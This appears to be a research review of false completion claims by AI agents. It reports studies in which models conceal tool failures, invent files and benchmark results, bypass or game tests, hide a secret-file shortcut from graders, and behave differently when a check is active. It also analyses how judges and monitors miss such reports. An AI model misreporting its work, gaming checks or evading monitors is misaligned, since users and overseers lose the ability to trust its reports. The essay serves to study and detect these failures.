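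To sort a claim, a researcher needs to know what was in the model's input when it wrote the claim, which may be less than what appeared during the run. If an error appeared at step 6 but the harness's summary of earlier turns left it out, the agent no longer has that evidence at step 40. Yin and colleagues don't make this distinction when they count belief failures, so their count combines all three kinds of claim.

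### The argument that the agent acted against its user

The argument has four premises:

1. The claim was false.
2. Evidence against it was in the model's input when it wrote the claim.
3. The model registered that evidence, so the evidence left some trace in its reasoning, actions or answers.
4. The model told the user otherwise.

In the run where the page asks for a refund method, the agent reports the return as filed. The shop's records show whether that claim is false, provided the agent's wording is clear. "I submitted the form" would be closer to the truth than "I've filed your return", because the agent did press the button.

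A recording of the browser isn't enough to establish the second premise. A person watching it would notice the red line at once, but the model may have received a reduced screenshot in which the line was illegible, or a page outline that omitted it. In either case, the agent didn't have the evidence.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. The agent might provide evidence for it by mentioning the missing refund method in its reasoning, or by going back and opening the refund menu. A researcher could also ask the agent afterwards whether the order has a return, but none of this evidence is conclusive. A model can mention an error in its reasoning and then dismiss it as a harmless warning, in which case its report is wrong but matches what it concluded. A model may also use an error message without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

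The fourth premise holds if the agent writes that the return is filed. It is weaker if the user asked for a one-word answer, or if the harness accepts only a few fixed replies and none fits a half-finished return.

Even if all four premises hold, they don't show why the agent gave the false report. Concluding that it acted against the user requires a fifth premise, that it gave the report because the user would believe it or because the run would then look successful. Without that premise, the agent may just have learned to end its runs with a success message.

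Researchers often use the word "deception" without this last premise. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies it to any response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, borrow a term from research on employees who mislead their superiors. They define "agentic upward deception" by an inequality:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

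Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the true record of the run. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. A false completion claim caused by a forged success message would also meet this definition, although few people would call it a lie.

### When agents could not open or download a file

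Guo and colleagues built 200 tasks in which the agent lacked something it needed, such as a working tool or the right document. The tasks covered eight settings, including medicine, law and economics. The researchers removed any wording that pressed the agent to invent an answer or warned it not to. Eleven models, none a current frontier model, attempted the tasks using file and search tools, without operating a screen.

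In three of the five task types, the agent had to answer a question from a file. In the other two, it had to find a document online, download it and usually do something with it. GPT-5 judged the results. The agent counted as honest if it disclosed the failure or its real source, even if only by hinting inside an invented file that the contents were synthetic.

| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average | Lowest and highest |
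|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tools disabled | Answered without disclosing the failure | 62.5% | GPT-4.1 27.5%, Kimi-K2 97.5% |
| File lacks the needed information | Answered without disclosing the gap | 76.4% | Llama-3.1-405B 55%, Kimi-K2 90% |
| File unreadable, similar file beside it | Silently used the similar file | 53.6% | Llama-3.1-405B 2.5%, GLM-4.5 90% |
| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 30%, two models 97.5% |
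| No download tool | Invented the file and saved it | 22.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 5%, Kimi-K2 42.5% |
| Document does not exist | Did not report the failure | 60.7% | GPT-5 0%, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus 82.5% |
| Document does not exist | Invented the file and saved it | 45.0% | GPT-5 0%, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus 70% |

The Kimi-K2 results in the last two rows repeat those of GLM-4.5, apparently because of a printing error. The study's averages and its later baseline for Kimi-K2 imply that the model concealed the failure in 87.5% of those runs and invented a file in 60%.

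In the worst cases, an agent wrote a medical record or policy report itself, saved it under the requested name, and analysed it as if it had downloaded it. In the return errand, this would be like an agent that can't download the shipping label, makes one, and tells the user that the label is ready to print. GPT-5 also often wrote a substitute file, but it usually labelled the contents as synthetic.

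When the follow-up question depended on the missing document, agents invented answers at average rates of 97.2% and 90.3% in the two download tasks. These figures appear to cover only runs in which the agent had concealed the failed download, since the percentages imply different total numbers of runs for different models. The second average also includes a zero for GPT-5, which had no runs to count because it concealed nothing in that task.

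The design of the disabled-tool runs comes close to meeting the argument's premises. The agent couldn't read the file, the tool returned an error, and in most runs the final answer didn't mention it. The published logs also contain some evidence that the agent registered the problem. In one run, the agent's search for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave the user a specific dose. But these logs come from ten runs that the researchers selected as representative. The rates in the table are based on what the agents delivered, so they can't show how often an agent's reasoning acknowledged the failure.

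#### Which instructions reduced the rates

The researchers then changed the instructions for three of the models with high rates. Each cell shows the percentage before and after the change:

| Change | Behaviour counted | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi-K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the required answer format | Failure not disclosed | 87.5 → 47.5 | 95.0 → 72.5 | 87.5 → 52.5 |
| Forbid guessing and ask for problems to be reported | Failure not disclosed, or similar file used silently | 63.8 → 25.0 | 83.3 → 50.0 | 77.5 → 30.0 |
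| Remove the task that follows the download | Failure not disclosed | 90.0 → 70.0 | 90.0 → 76.3 | 62.5 → 60.0 |
| Remove the task that follows the download | File invented | 52.5 → 52.5 | 51.3 → 56.3 | 40.0 → 46.3 |
| Remove hints about the document's contents | File invented | 52.5 → 53.8 | 51.3 → 47.5 | 40.0 → 43.8 |

Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. An agent that must reply with "B" can't easily add that it couldn't open the file, so the format explains part of the original concealment rate. But when the agents could answer freely, they still concealed about half or more of the failures.

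Guo and colleagues call the effect of the explicit rules "limited", which seems too pessimistic for these three models. The rules cut the rates of undisclosed failure by two-fifths to three-fifths, although the remaining rates of 25% to 50% are still high. An agent can't report an error it never noticed, so the drop suggests that many of the agents had the necessary information. The rules may also have made them read the tool's output more carefully, and some agents may have taken the original question as a request for their best guess.

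The researchers' explanation doesn't require intent to deceive. They suggest that training favours answers that are fluent and look complete, and that a tool error often appears as a line of text with no instructions about what to do next. The agent may treat the error as minor and continue as if the tool had worked.

### Changing who will check

Later coding experiments tested motives more directly by changing one detail of a run at a time. In the main task, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard's charts load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. It was told to mark its work as ready if it succeeded, and otherwise to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. An automatic test normally checked the charts' speed and appearance, but according to the instructions it was temporarily switched off.

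In two of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by degrading the charts, noted in its reasoning that the test wouldn't catch this, and marked the work as ready. The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from step 111, just before the decision. When they added a notice that the test was running again, the false submissions stopped. A similar notice that the test was still off had at most a small effect, so the first notice didn't work merely by reminding the model of the test.

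This is good evidence that the prospect of a check changed the model's behaviour in that run. An agent that had overlooked the changed charts would have had no reason to respond to only one of the notices. But the researchers chose a rare run because it looked dishonest, so the result doesn't show how common this motive is.

The same model also made false claims for a different reason. In another run, heavy load on the computer made the timings erratic, with typical results between 164 and 811 milliseconds and none under 150. The model added 129 milliseconds for one part of the work to a guess of about 20 for the rest, got 149, and claimed to have met the target. When the researchers restarted this run with the test switched back on, the model still marked its work as ready in 55 of 57 attempts, compared with 73 of 96 without the test. In its reasoning, it planned to rely on the test result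 and try again if the work failed, which an agent trying to hide a failure would be unlikely to do.

Final reports were sometimes false even when the reasoning contained no plan to mislead. When the researchers repeatedly regenerated the end of the run with erratic timings, the model invented benchmark results in 38 of 100 descriptions of its work. Its reasoning beforehand was often just a note that it would now summarise what it had done. In another task, the user asked for a dark colour scheme and a screenshot of the result, but the machine had no browser to take one. In 22 of 175 runs, the model did not mention that its screenshot was a placeholder.

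#### Asking the agent directly

The clearest gap between a model's reasoning and its report came from gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model. It had to add a check that blocks faulty code, fix the faults, and make sure its own work passed the check. In several runs, it bypassed the check instead. The researchers then asked the model whether the task was fully complete and correct. In 92% of its replies, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it wasn't, but it told the user so in only 33% of the replies.

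In a number-guessing puzzle, where the model had sometimes read the answer from a secret file, the corresponding figures were 62% and 15%. When the researchers asked the model to summarize its method as part of the grade, it left out the secret file in 46 of the 50 runs in which it had cheated. The model cheated much less when told that a grader would review its commands.

These replies meet all four premises and give some evidence for the missing one, because the model's behavior depended on what the grader would see. They concern one modest model in tasks that gave it an incentive to cheat. The same model often made false claims in the lone developer's browser experiment, so the same follow-up question would be worth asking there.

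Having an honest alternative can also greatly change an agent's behavior. In a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote code specifically to satisfy the test in 12.2% of runs. When the researchers gave the model a way to ask the user a question, the rate fell to 0.4%.

### OpenAI's honesty tests

Developers can test for false reports before they release a model. OpenAI has done so since GPT-5, although most of its published results concern coding or broken information tools. The percentages below are shares of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive:

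| Models compared | Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | Coding tasks with an obstacle the agent can't remove | Coding | 17% and 47% |
| GPT-5 and o3 | Questions that need a browsing tool, which is disabled or returns errors | Web lookup | 11% and 61% |
| GPT-5 and o3 | Questions about a chart whose image is missing | Image questions | 9% and 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | New replies to past ChatGPT conversations | Ordinary chat | About 30% fewer misrepresentations of completed work for Sol |
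| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports | Coding | Sol's rate about four times Astra's |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | A question that needs search, with no search tool available | Web lookup | Sol's rate about ten times Astra's |

The figures for GPT-5 are for its reasoning version, which OpenAI trained on partly or entirely impossible tasks, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. These included coding tasks with missing access, broken tools and requests that lacked essential information. The tests used the same kinds of situation, so they are better evidence that the training worked in those situations than that the model reports honestly in others.

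Guo and colleagues' results suggest the improvement didn't fully carry over. GPT-5 concealed the failure in 62.5% of their tasks with a disabled file reader, compared with the 11% that OpenAI reports for broken browsing tools. The answer format may explain some of the difference. When the document didn't exist, GPT-5 disclosed the failure every time.

OpenAI later extended its deception checks to more ordinary requests, using prompts representative of normal use for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the method for Sol, the largest model in that family. OpenAI takes past conversations with GPT-5.5, has Sol write a new final reply to each, and has a judge model label the replies. The 30% drop in misrepresented work was measured this way. The result is tentative, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and didn't correct for the number of categories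 it tested. The method also excludes conversations with images, so it can't cover agents that work from screenshots.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for false reports of completed actions, available tools, verification and work still running in the background. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the tests left out an instruction that is included in OpenAI's products and meant to prevent such reports. Users of those products may therefore see lower rates. Astra also attempted tasks in browsers and workplace applications, but this part of the evaluation counted unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data, so it can't show whether an agent falsely claimed to have completed a return.

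#### What the models' reasoning adds

One coding case from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol meets the four premises, if the monitoring system that flagged it described it accurately. Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, "even though it knew it had not". When someone challenged the statement, Sol found that the script had been given the expected answer. But "knew" is the monitor's summary of the model's reasoning, and the case doesn't show what Sol would have gained from the false statement.

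In a test with unreliable tools, Sol often recognised in its reasoning that a tool was unavailable. It then treated the failure as temporary, considered ways around it, or planned to be open about it, yet its final message could still present unverified work as finished. GPT-5.5 more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. OpenAI reports Sol's behaviour as a problem for monitoring, because a program that reads only Sol's reasoning would miss many of its false reports. The behaviour also makes motive harder to judge, since a model that planned to be open and then wasn't doesn't seem to have planned to deceive.

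Sol's reasoning often discussed how a grader would judge it, particularly on impossible coding tasks in the honesty tests, so some of its honest answers may reflect a suspicion that it was being tested. According to OpenAI, Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating details there. The absence of such details in Astra's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good intent than it would be for an earlier model.

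### Bad eyesight or a wish to look successful

False claims may be honest mistakes that agents make because they perceive poorly and check too little. This reading easily explains misled claims, and it fits the finding that agents report a permission error or a reappearing login form much more often than they notice a truncated table. It also fits the erratic-timing run, in which the model's arithmetic was careless but it let the test decide the outcome. On this reading, the agent that overlooks the missing refund method did try to return the item but worked too hastily.

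This account doesn't easily explain the invented files. An agent that writes a document and saves it under the name of one it couldn't download hasn't misread the screen. Misreading the screen also can't explain why gpt-oss-120b acknowledged unfinished work in its reasoning and then told the user that the work was complete.

The other reading is that agents are disposed to please the user or appear successful, and that this shapes their reports when the evidence is unfavourable. OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning can reward a model for overconfidence or for tricking a fallible grader, because both sometimes earn high scores. This disposition would explain why removing the required answer format or adding a rule to report problems reduces concealment.

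The direction of the errors also matters, because poor perception alone should sometimes lead an agent to report failure after a success. The CURA desktop agent never did so, but its instructions gave it little opportunity to report failure. In WebPageBench, Fara-1.5-27B missed its own successes as often as it declared failed tasks finished, which looks much more like ordinary error.

A model may tend to appear successful without planning to, because it has learned that work usually ends with a confident summary and produces one whatever happened. Or it may adjust its report to what the reader can check. Both would mislead the user, but only the second is deception in the ordinary sense.

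For web and computer-use agents, the published evidence suggests that false claims by misled agents are mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether other false claims are mistakes or deceptions. The evidence for a disposition to appear successful comes mainly from coding and file tasks, where it is strong for some models. Those models probably have the same disposition in web and computer-use tasks, though it may not be equally common there.

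### An experiment that would separate the readings

Researchers could test this by changing only whether the agent is told that the user will check, and keeping everything else it sees the same. They could take a run of the return errand up to the point where the page shows "Choose a refund method" and the order page shows no return, then have the model write its closing message many times without taking further steps. Half of the attempts would include a notice that the user will open the order page tonight, and the other half would include an equally long notice that the user won't look at the order again. In a separate set of attempts, researchers would ask the model whether the order has a return.

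| Answer to the question | Closing message | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually wrong | False with either notice | The model missed or misread the evidence |
| Usually right | False equally often with either notice | A habit of reporting success |
| Usually right | False mainly when the user won't check | The report depends on the chance of discovery |

The last result would be the strongest evidence of deception. The agent can't take further steps, so the notice about the user's plans couldn't lead it to inspect the shop's site again. The notice might still make the agent reread the evidence it already has, so researchers would need a third notice that stresses accuracy without mentioning a check. If that notice reduced false reports just as much, carelessness would be the better explanation.

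## Checking completion claims automatically

Software can check an agent's report before the user relies on it. Automatic checks differ in how much they depend on the agent they are checking. From most to least dependent, the main options are:

| Checker | Evidence it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, asked to check again | Its memory of the run, perhaps a new look at the page | It may repeat its own misunderstanding |
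| A judge model that reads the run's record | The agent's messages, commands and the replies to them | The agent wrote much of the evidence |
| A judge model that looks at the screen | The last screenshot, or all of them | It sees only pages the agent opened |
| A checker that opens the application | The order page, file or setting after the run | It costs more and needs access |

Using a different model as the judge doesn't by itself make a check independent. If the agent never opened the order page after filing a return, a judge limited to the run's record has no evidence of what that page would have shown.

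### Asking the agent to check again

The easiest check is to instruct the agent to verify the result before reporting it. BreakingWeb's agents had such an instruction and still often reported failed runs as finished. Asking the agent a direct question doesn't reliably help either, as gpt-oss-120b's replies in the coding experiments showed.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested how well agents track their own progress. In simulated telecom support, agents had to end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage, such as "ready to act" or "completed". A program worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated system.

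GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 tagged 87% to 89% of messages correctly once the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% while work was under way. Most of the wrong tags named an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra's tags, by contrast, were always correct during the work after the researchers removed a wrapper around its replies, but it recognised completion only 48% of the time. An agent like this could tell a user to redo a task that had already succeeded.

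In another experiment with scripted tasks, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of reports that wrongly claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the state of the task was the same. Some agents may have meant that their own part was finished, but a user who reads "completed" would still be misled.

Reminders and different reasoning settings didn't generally fix the reports. These experiments tested status tags, though, not a second look at the result. An agent told to open the order page and look for the return gets new evidence, which it doesn't get from rereading its own messages.

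### A judge that reads the record

A separate judge model has no completion claim of its own to defend, but the record it reads includes the agent's. The most detailed test of such judges on false claims is Advani's study, which used 9,876 published customer-service runs by eight model families. The agents succeeded in 8,146 of them. The failures ended very differently in the three types of task:

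| Domain | Failed runs | False claim | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In telecom, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, while in the other two domains only the agent had access. It seems plausible that a customer who can say "it still isn't working" would prevent many false claims, but this wasn't a controlled experiment. Telecom was the only domain with such a customer, had different tasks and rules, and produced just 15 false claims. The labelling program also counted any message about transferring the customer to a human as an honest failure, and some telecom tasks require such a transfer.

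#### How well the judges did

Advani gave about 295 runs to five judge models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge classified the task as complete or not and gave a confidence level. In different versions of the test, the judge read the full record, used a checklist, reviewed the conversation turn by turn, read the record without the agent's closing message, or read it without any of the agent's messages.

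The study scores judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a judge gives each run a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S_false > S_true) + ½ Pr(S_false = S_true)

A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The best result in any version was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading records without the closing message. Judges given the benchmark's own task specification, including the expected actions, did not beat that score. Some combinations of judge and version did slightly worse than guessing.

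Newer judges may do better than these. The failure with the full specification is still striking, because the judge had a list of expected actions to compare with the record.

#### Why a confident ending helps a false claim

A judge that can't see the database has to infer the outcome from the record. The message "Your refund has been processed" is normally reasonable evidence of success, since agents in this collection succeeded in 82% of runs. But it doesn't help the judge tell false claims from true ones, because successful and failed runs can both end with that message.

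Advani found that judges gave runs with confident endings failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted a problem. Part of that gap is justified, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. In a smaller test that better isolated the effect of wording, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success and left the rest of each record unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

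Confident wording doesn't fully explain the judges' poor performance. Removing the agent's closing message improved the scores of four of the five judges, but only to between 0.52 and 0.64. The judges may also have failed to compare the agent's actions with what the customer wanted.

#### Simple text classifiers

Advani then trained much simpler classifiers on labelled examples. They score a run only by how often certain words and word pairs occur in it. On tasks absent from their training data, two of these classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85. A small neural language model trained for the same purpose did no better.

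The classifiers learned which wording tends to accompany false claims in this collection. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought one of these scores back to 0.83. A company could therefore adapt such a classifier to its own service, but it would first need reliable labels.

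Even the 0.83 may partly reflect which domain each run came from. Telecom supplied 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false claims. A program that flagged every airline and retail run as suspicious but no telecom runs would score about 0.71 on the whole collection without checking any outcomes.

The classifiers could still help reviewers decide which runs to read. If reviewers can read one run in ten, the runs picked by one classifier would include 72% of all false claims, and half of the picked runs would contain one. The best judge's picks would include only 13% of the false claims, though 58% of the picked runs would contain one. That percentage is higher than the classifier's only because nearly half of the runs in the judge's test contained false claims, compared with about 7% in the classifier's test. With the classifier's mix of runs, only about 11% of the judge's picks would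 contain false claims.

#### What the study can and can't support

The agents in these tests called software tools and didn't operate screens, so the figures don't apply directly to web agents. The labels also come from word patterns in the closing messages, which could favor a classifier that reads words. Advani checked for this by training a classifier without the closing messages, and its AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, though this was in an easier test where the same tasks could appear in training.

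AppWorld, the study's second benchmark, avoids this labelling problem because its labels come from the agents' status field. Advani reports scores of 0.95 for a classifier and at most 0.54 for judges. But every run in this comparison had failed, and the judges were asked whether the task was complete. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and, if equally confident each time, scored 0.5. The classifier was trained to predict whether the agent had written "success" or "fail" in the status field, which a monitor could read directly. The AppWorld runs also come from old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. The customer-service results are much stronger evidence that these judges are poor at detecting false claims.

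### A judge that looks at the final screen

A judge that sees the final screen but not the agent's report can't be influenced by the report's wording. *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) tested such judges on 1,260 tasks in 42 built-in macOS applications. Three agents attempted the tasks, and five vision-language models (models that read images as well as text) used the instruction and the last screenshot to judge whether each task was done. Their verdicts matched human labels in 52% to 73% of cases, depending on the judge and the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge for all three agents.

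When a judge rejected a run, the agent received the judge's reasons and tried once more from the current state. Across agents and judges, success rates rose by an average of 27% in relative terms. An increase of that size would take an agent from 40% to about 51%. Weaker agents gained most. The study did not test agents that tried again without the judge's reasons, so the second attempt alone may account for some of the gain.

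The same researchers later compared operating systems. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, gave the same five judges the final screenshots from three benchmarks and compared their verdicts with the benchmarks' own:

| Measure | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82–91% | 66–75% | 68–79% |
| Brier score | 0.058–0.112 | 0.091–0.167 | 0.074–0.141 |
| Agreement between pairs of judges (κ) | 0.61–0.76 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.59–0.71 |

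The Brier score measures how well a judge's stated confidence fits the outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the judge's probability of success for each run and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Cohen's κ measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each passed half of the runs, a κ of 0.66 would mean they disagreed on about one run in six.

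GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more accurate and better calibrated than the three open models. GPT-4o's calibration looks almost too good. On Windows it misjudged 29% of runs but had a Brier score of 0.091. If it judged a run complete whenever it put the probability of success above 50%, that score implies that its average confidence in its wrong verdicts was at most about 56%. A product could use such a judge and ask the user for help when the judge's confidence is low, but the result needs to be replicated first.

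GPT-4o's accuracy on macOS was 91% in the later study but only 61% to 69% in the earlier one, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of tasks and labels, and the higher figure doesn't show that macOS is easy to check. The later study doesn't report how many runs succeeded. If most failed, a judge that always answered "not done" would look accurate. All five judges are old, and newer ones probably read screens better, but the last screenshot still can't show whether a file was saved in another folder.

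### A judge that looks at every screen

Evidence about a return may appear only briefly in the middle of a run. Showing a judge every screenshot ensures that this evidence is included, but the judge may miss the important screenshot among dozens. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, Microsoft's attempt to solve this problem.

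The verifier first writes a list of criteria from the user's instruction alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. For the return errand, the criteria might include choosing the right item and submitting the request. The verifier then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones closely. It scores the run once from the agent's actions and again with the screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent claims. If a criterion passes the first time but fails the second, the agent may have invented a result. A separate step checks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the basket.

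The verifier also scores the agent's conduct separately from the outcome. An agent blocked by a login wall may get full marks for conduct, but the task still counts as not done.

Rosset and colleagues compared it with two earlier judges on 106 runs from Online-Mind2Web, which outside annotators had labelled. Two error rates matter to a user:

- miss rate = failed runs that the checker passes ÷ all failed runs
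- false-alarm rate = successful runs that the checker rejects ÷ all successful runs

The Universal Verifier missed 8% of failures, compared with 40% for WebJudge and 60% for WebVoyager's judge. But it rejected 31% of successful runs, while the other two rejected 12%. These rejection rates are rough because only about 17 of the runs were successful.

Using a stronger model in the older judges reduced misses but increased false alarms. On Microsoft's own set of 140 runs, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge cut the miss rate from 45% to 10% and raised the false-alarm rate from 24% to 44%. The Universal Verifier's miss rate on these runs was 1%, but its developers had used them to refine it, so the outside annotators' set is the fairer test.

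Human labels are uncertain too. After the outside annotators read the verifier's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed real errors or deferred to a persuasive explanation.

### A checker that opens the application

The most independent checker looks at the result itself. After a book purchase, for example, it can open the order page and look for the book, without repeating the search or the payment. Cui, Huang and colleagues built a checker called VAGEN that inspects the result in this way when the record of the agent's run isn't enough (*Agentic Reward Modeling*, 2026).

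VAGEN starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's plans and opinions. If these don't settle the matter, it retrieves earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands on the machine or operates the application. The researchers compared it with other checkers on OSWorld-Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge model in every case, so the table mainly shows the effect of the evidence and how each checker uses it:

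| Evidence available to the checker | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs | Accuracy, UI-TARS-1.5-7B runs |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Last screenshot and list of actions | 79.8% | 82.2% |
| Screenshots from the last 15 steps | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| The same screenshots plus the agent's actions and text | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| Run record and access to the machine (VAGEN) | 92.9% | 93.4% |

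These figures measure agreement with human labels. UI-TARS failed most of its tasks, so a checker that rejected every run would be correct about 70% of the time. Giving the checker the agent's actions and text as well improved accuracy slightly for the stronger agent and reduced it for the weaker one. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a similar ranking in *SCOUT*, which tests a newer checker of the same name. SCOUT also leaves out the agent's reasoning. It first lists what to check, without access to any tools, then checks those items using files, settings, the live screen and old screenshots. On AutoElicit-Bench, a set of desktop tasks for testing safety, SCOUT's F1 score for judging completion was 74.5 out of 100, compared with about 69 for two other checkers with access to the machine, 56.7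 for a judge given all the screenshots and 43.5 for a judge given only the last one.

SCOUT's advantage over other tool-using checkers is less certain than the advantage of tool-using checkers over those that rely on screenshots. Each checker with access to the machine judged a separate set of new runs, and when the researchers changed the model that did the tasks, VAGEN scored higher than SCOUT (79.7 against 76.7). SCOUT is mainly designed to detect unsafe actions, which it did much better than VAGEN. In one case, a user asked an agent only to add recipients to an email. SCOUT checked the live window and saw from a "Sending" message that the agent had begun to send the email without permission.

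*OpenComputer* (2026) uses ordinary software for more of the checking. Each application has a companion program that queries its state and returns the answer as structured data. The developers test these programs against the real application, because a faulty query would produce false verdicts. This approach works when the checker can run on the same machine as the application. On a live shopping site, an outside checker can usually access only the customer's account pages.

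### How much a passed check should reassure the user

Suppose an agent sends 100 "done" messages about purchases and 20 are false, close to the 19% in the CURA desktop study. Without any check, a user can be 80% confident that a message is true. Suppose WebJudge then examines every run, with the error rates Rosset and colleagues measured. It passes 88% of the 80 true messages, or about 70, and 40% of the 20 false ones, or 8. Of the 78 messages that pass, about 90% are true.

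In general, let q be the share of claims that are false, m the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate. The user's confidence in a claim that has passed the check should be:

(1 − q)(1 − a) / [(1 − q)(1 − a) + qm]

The last three columns below apply this arithmetic to the three judges:

| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Confidence after a pass, if 20% of claims are false | Confidence after a pass, if 80% are false | Rejected purchases that had gone through, if 20% are false |
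|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 60% | 12% | 85% | 27% | 55% |
| WebJudge | 40% | 12% | 90% | 35% | 44% |
| Universal Verifier | 8% | 31% | 97% | 68% | 57% |

The 80% case resembles DevicesWorld's multi-device tasks. There, a completion claim accepted by even the best of the three judges has roughly a one-in-three chance of being false.

The calculation assumes that judges miss false claims at the same rate as other failures. They may miss false claims more often, because a run that ends in one can look more finished than a run in which the agent got stuck. Running the same judge twice is of limited use, because a missing screenshot that misled it the first time could mislead it again.

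### The cost of checking, and the second purchase

Advani's word classifier takes about a thousandth of a second per run, and a call to a judge model takes about four seconds. A checker that opens the application takes much longer. Cui and colleagues report that VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps to check a desktop task that had taken the agent 28.5. Without the tools for opening applications, VAGEN used less than half as many images and output tokens, but its accuracy, measured against the benchmark's scripts, fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

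Chen and colleagues found that a judge given every screenshot used about 2.8 times as many tokens as SCOUT, which retrieves only the screenshots it selects. The right amount of checking also depends on the task, and a payment or return usually justifies checking the order page.

A more serious risk is that the agent will repeat a purchase that already went through because the check wrongly rejected it. In the example above, the Universal Verifier would reject about 43 of the 100 purchases, including 25 that had gone through. If the agent repeated all the rejected purchases, it could create 25 duplicate orders while trying to fix 18 missing ones. WebJudge would reject fewer purchases and risk about 10 duplicates. With automatic retries, the Universal Verifier could therefore cause the most unwanted purchases, even though it best protects the user from false claims.

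The retry experiments don't measure this danger. Sumyk and Kosovan had their agents continue from the current state, but their tasks excluded anything that needed an account login. SCOUT resets the test machine before each new attempt, which a user can't do with a real shop. If a checker rejects a claimed purchase, the agent should therefore look at the order history again and place a new order only if the first one clearly didn't go through. Even that isn't completely safe if the shop takes a few minutes to list new orders.

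The check should also leave the account unchanged. Cui and colleagues observed that checking mostly involves reading, so they tested a version of VAGEN that couldn't alter the evidence. They could then run several checks in a row on the same machine and take a majority vote, and accuracy improved. On a shopping site, such a checker could open the order page but not press "Buy" or resubmit a form.

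## What Operator, ChatGPT agent and similar products ask and report

Commercial agents leave much of the checking to the user. Before placing an order, an agent may ask the user to approve it (a confirmation request). Afterwards, it may show evidence that the order went through, such as an order number or a receipt (an outcome confirmation). Neither guarantees the other, since a user may approve an order that the shop never records, or an agent may buy something without asking and then show a genuine receipt. OpenAI has published detailed figures on how often its agents ask first, but its computer-use figures don't show how often the agents' final messages are true.

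### Buying a pair of shoes

The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on Operator, sorts tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. In the report's example, buying the wrong shoes would be a nuisance, so Operator had to ask before buying a pair. It was not allowed to buy or sell stocks at all.

Suppose a user asks Operator for a particular pair of shoes in size 42. At the shop's login page, Operator pauses and asks the user to take over its virtual browser. The user types the password, and perhaps a card number, then hands back control. ChatGPT agent worked much the same way, and OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user was in control.

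Takeover protects the password, but it also keeps the agent from seeing what else the user does. If the user goes on to press "Place order", the agent sees only the page that is open when it regains control. After takeover, the agent sometimes had to re-establish the run or ask the user to take over again. An agent that lost track of its progress after a payment might start a second order, although it should still ask before submitting it.

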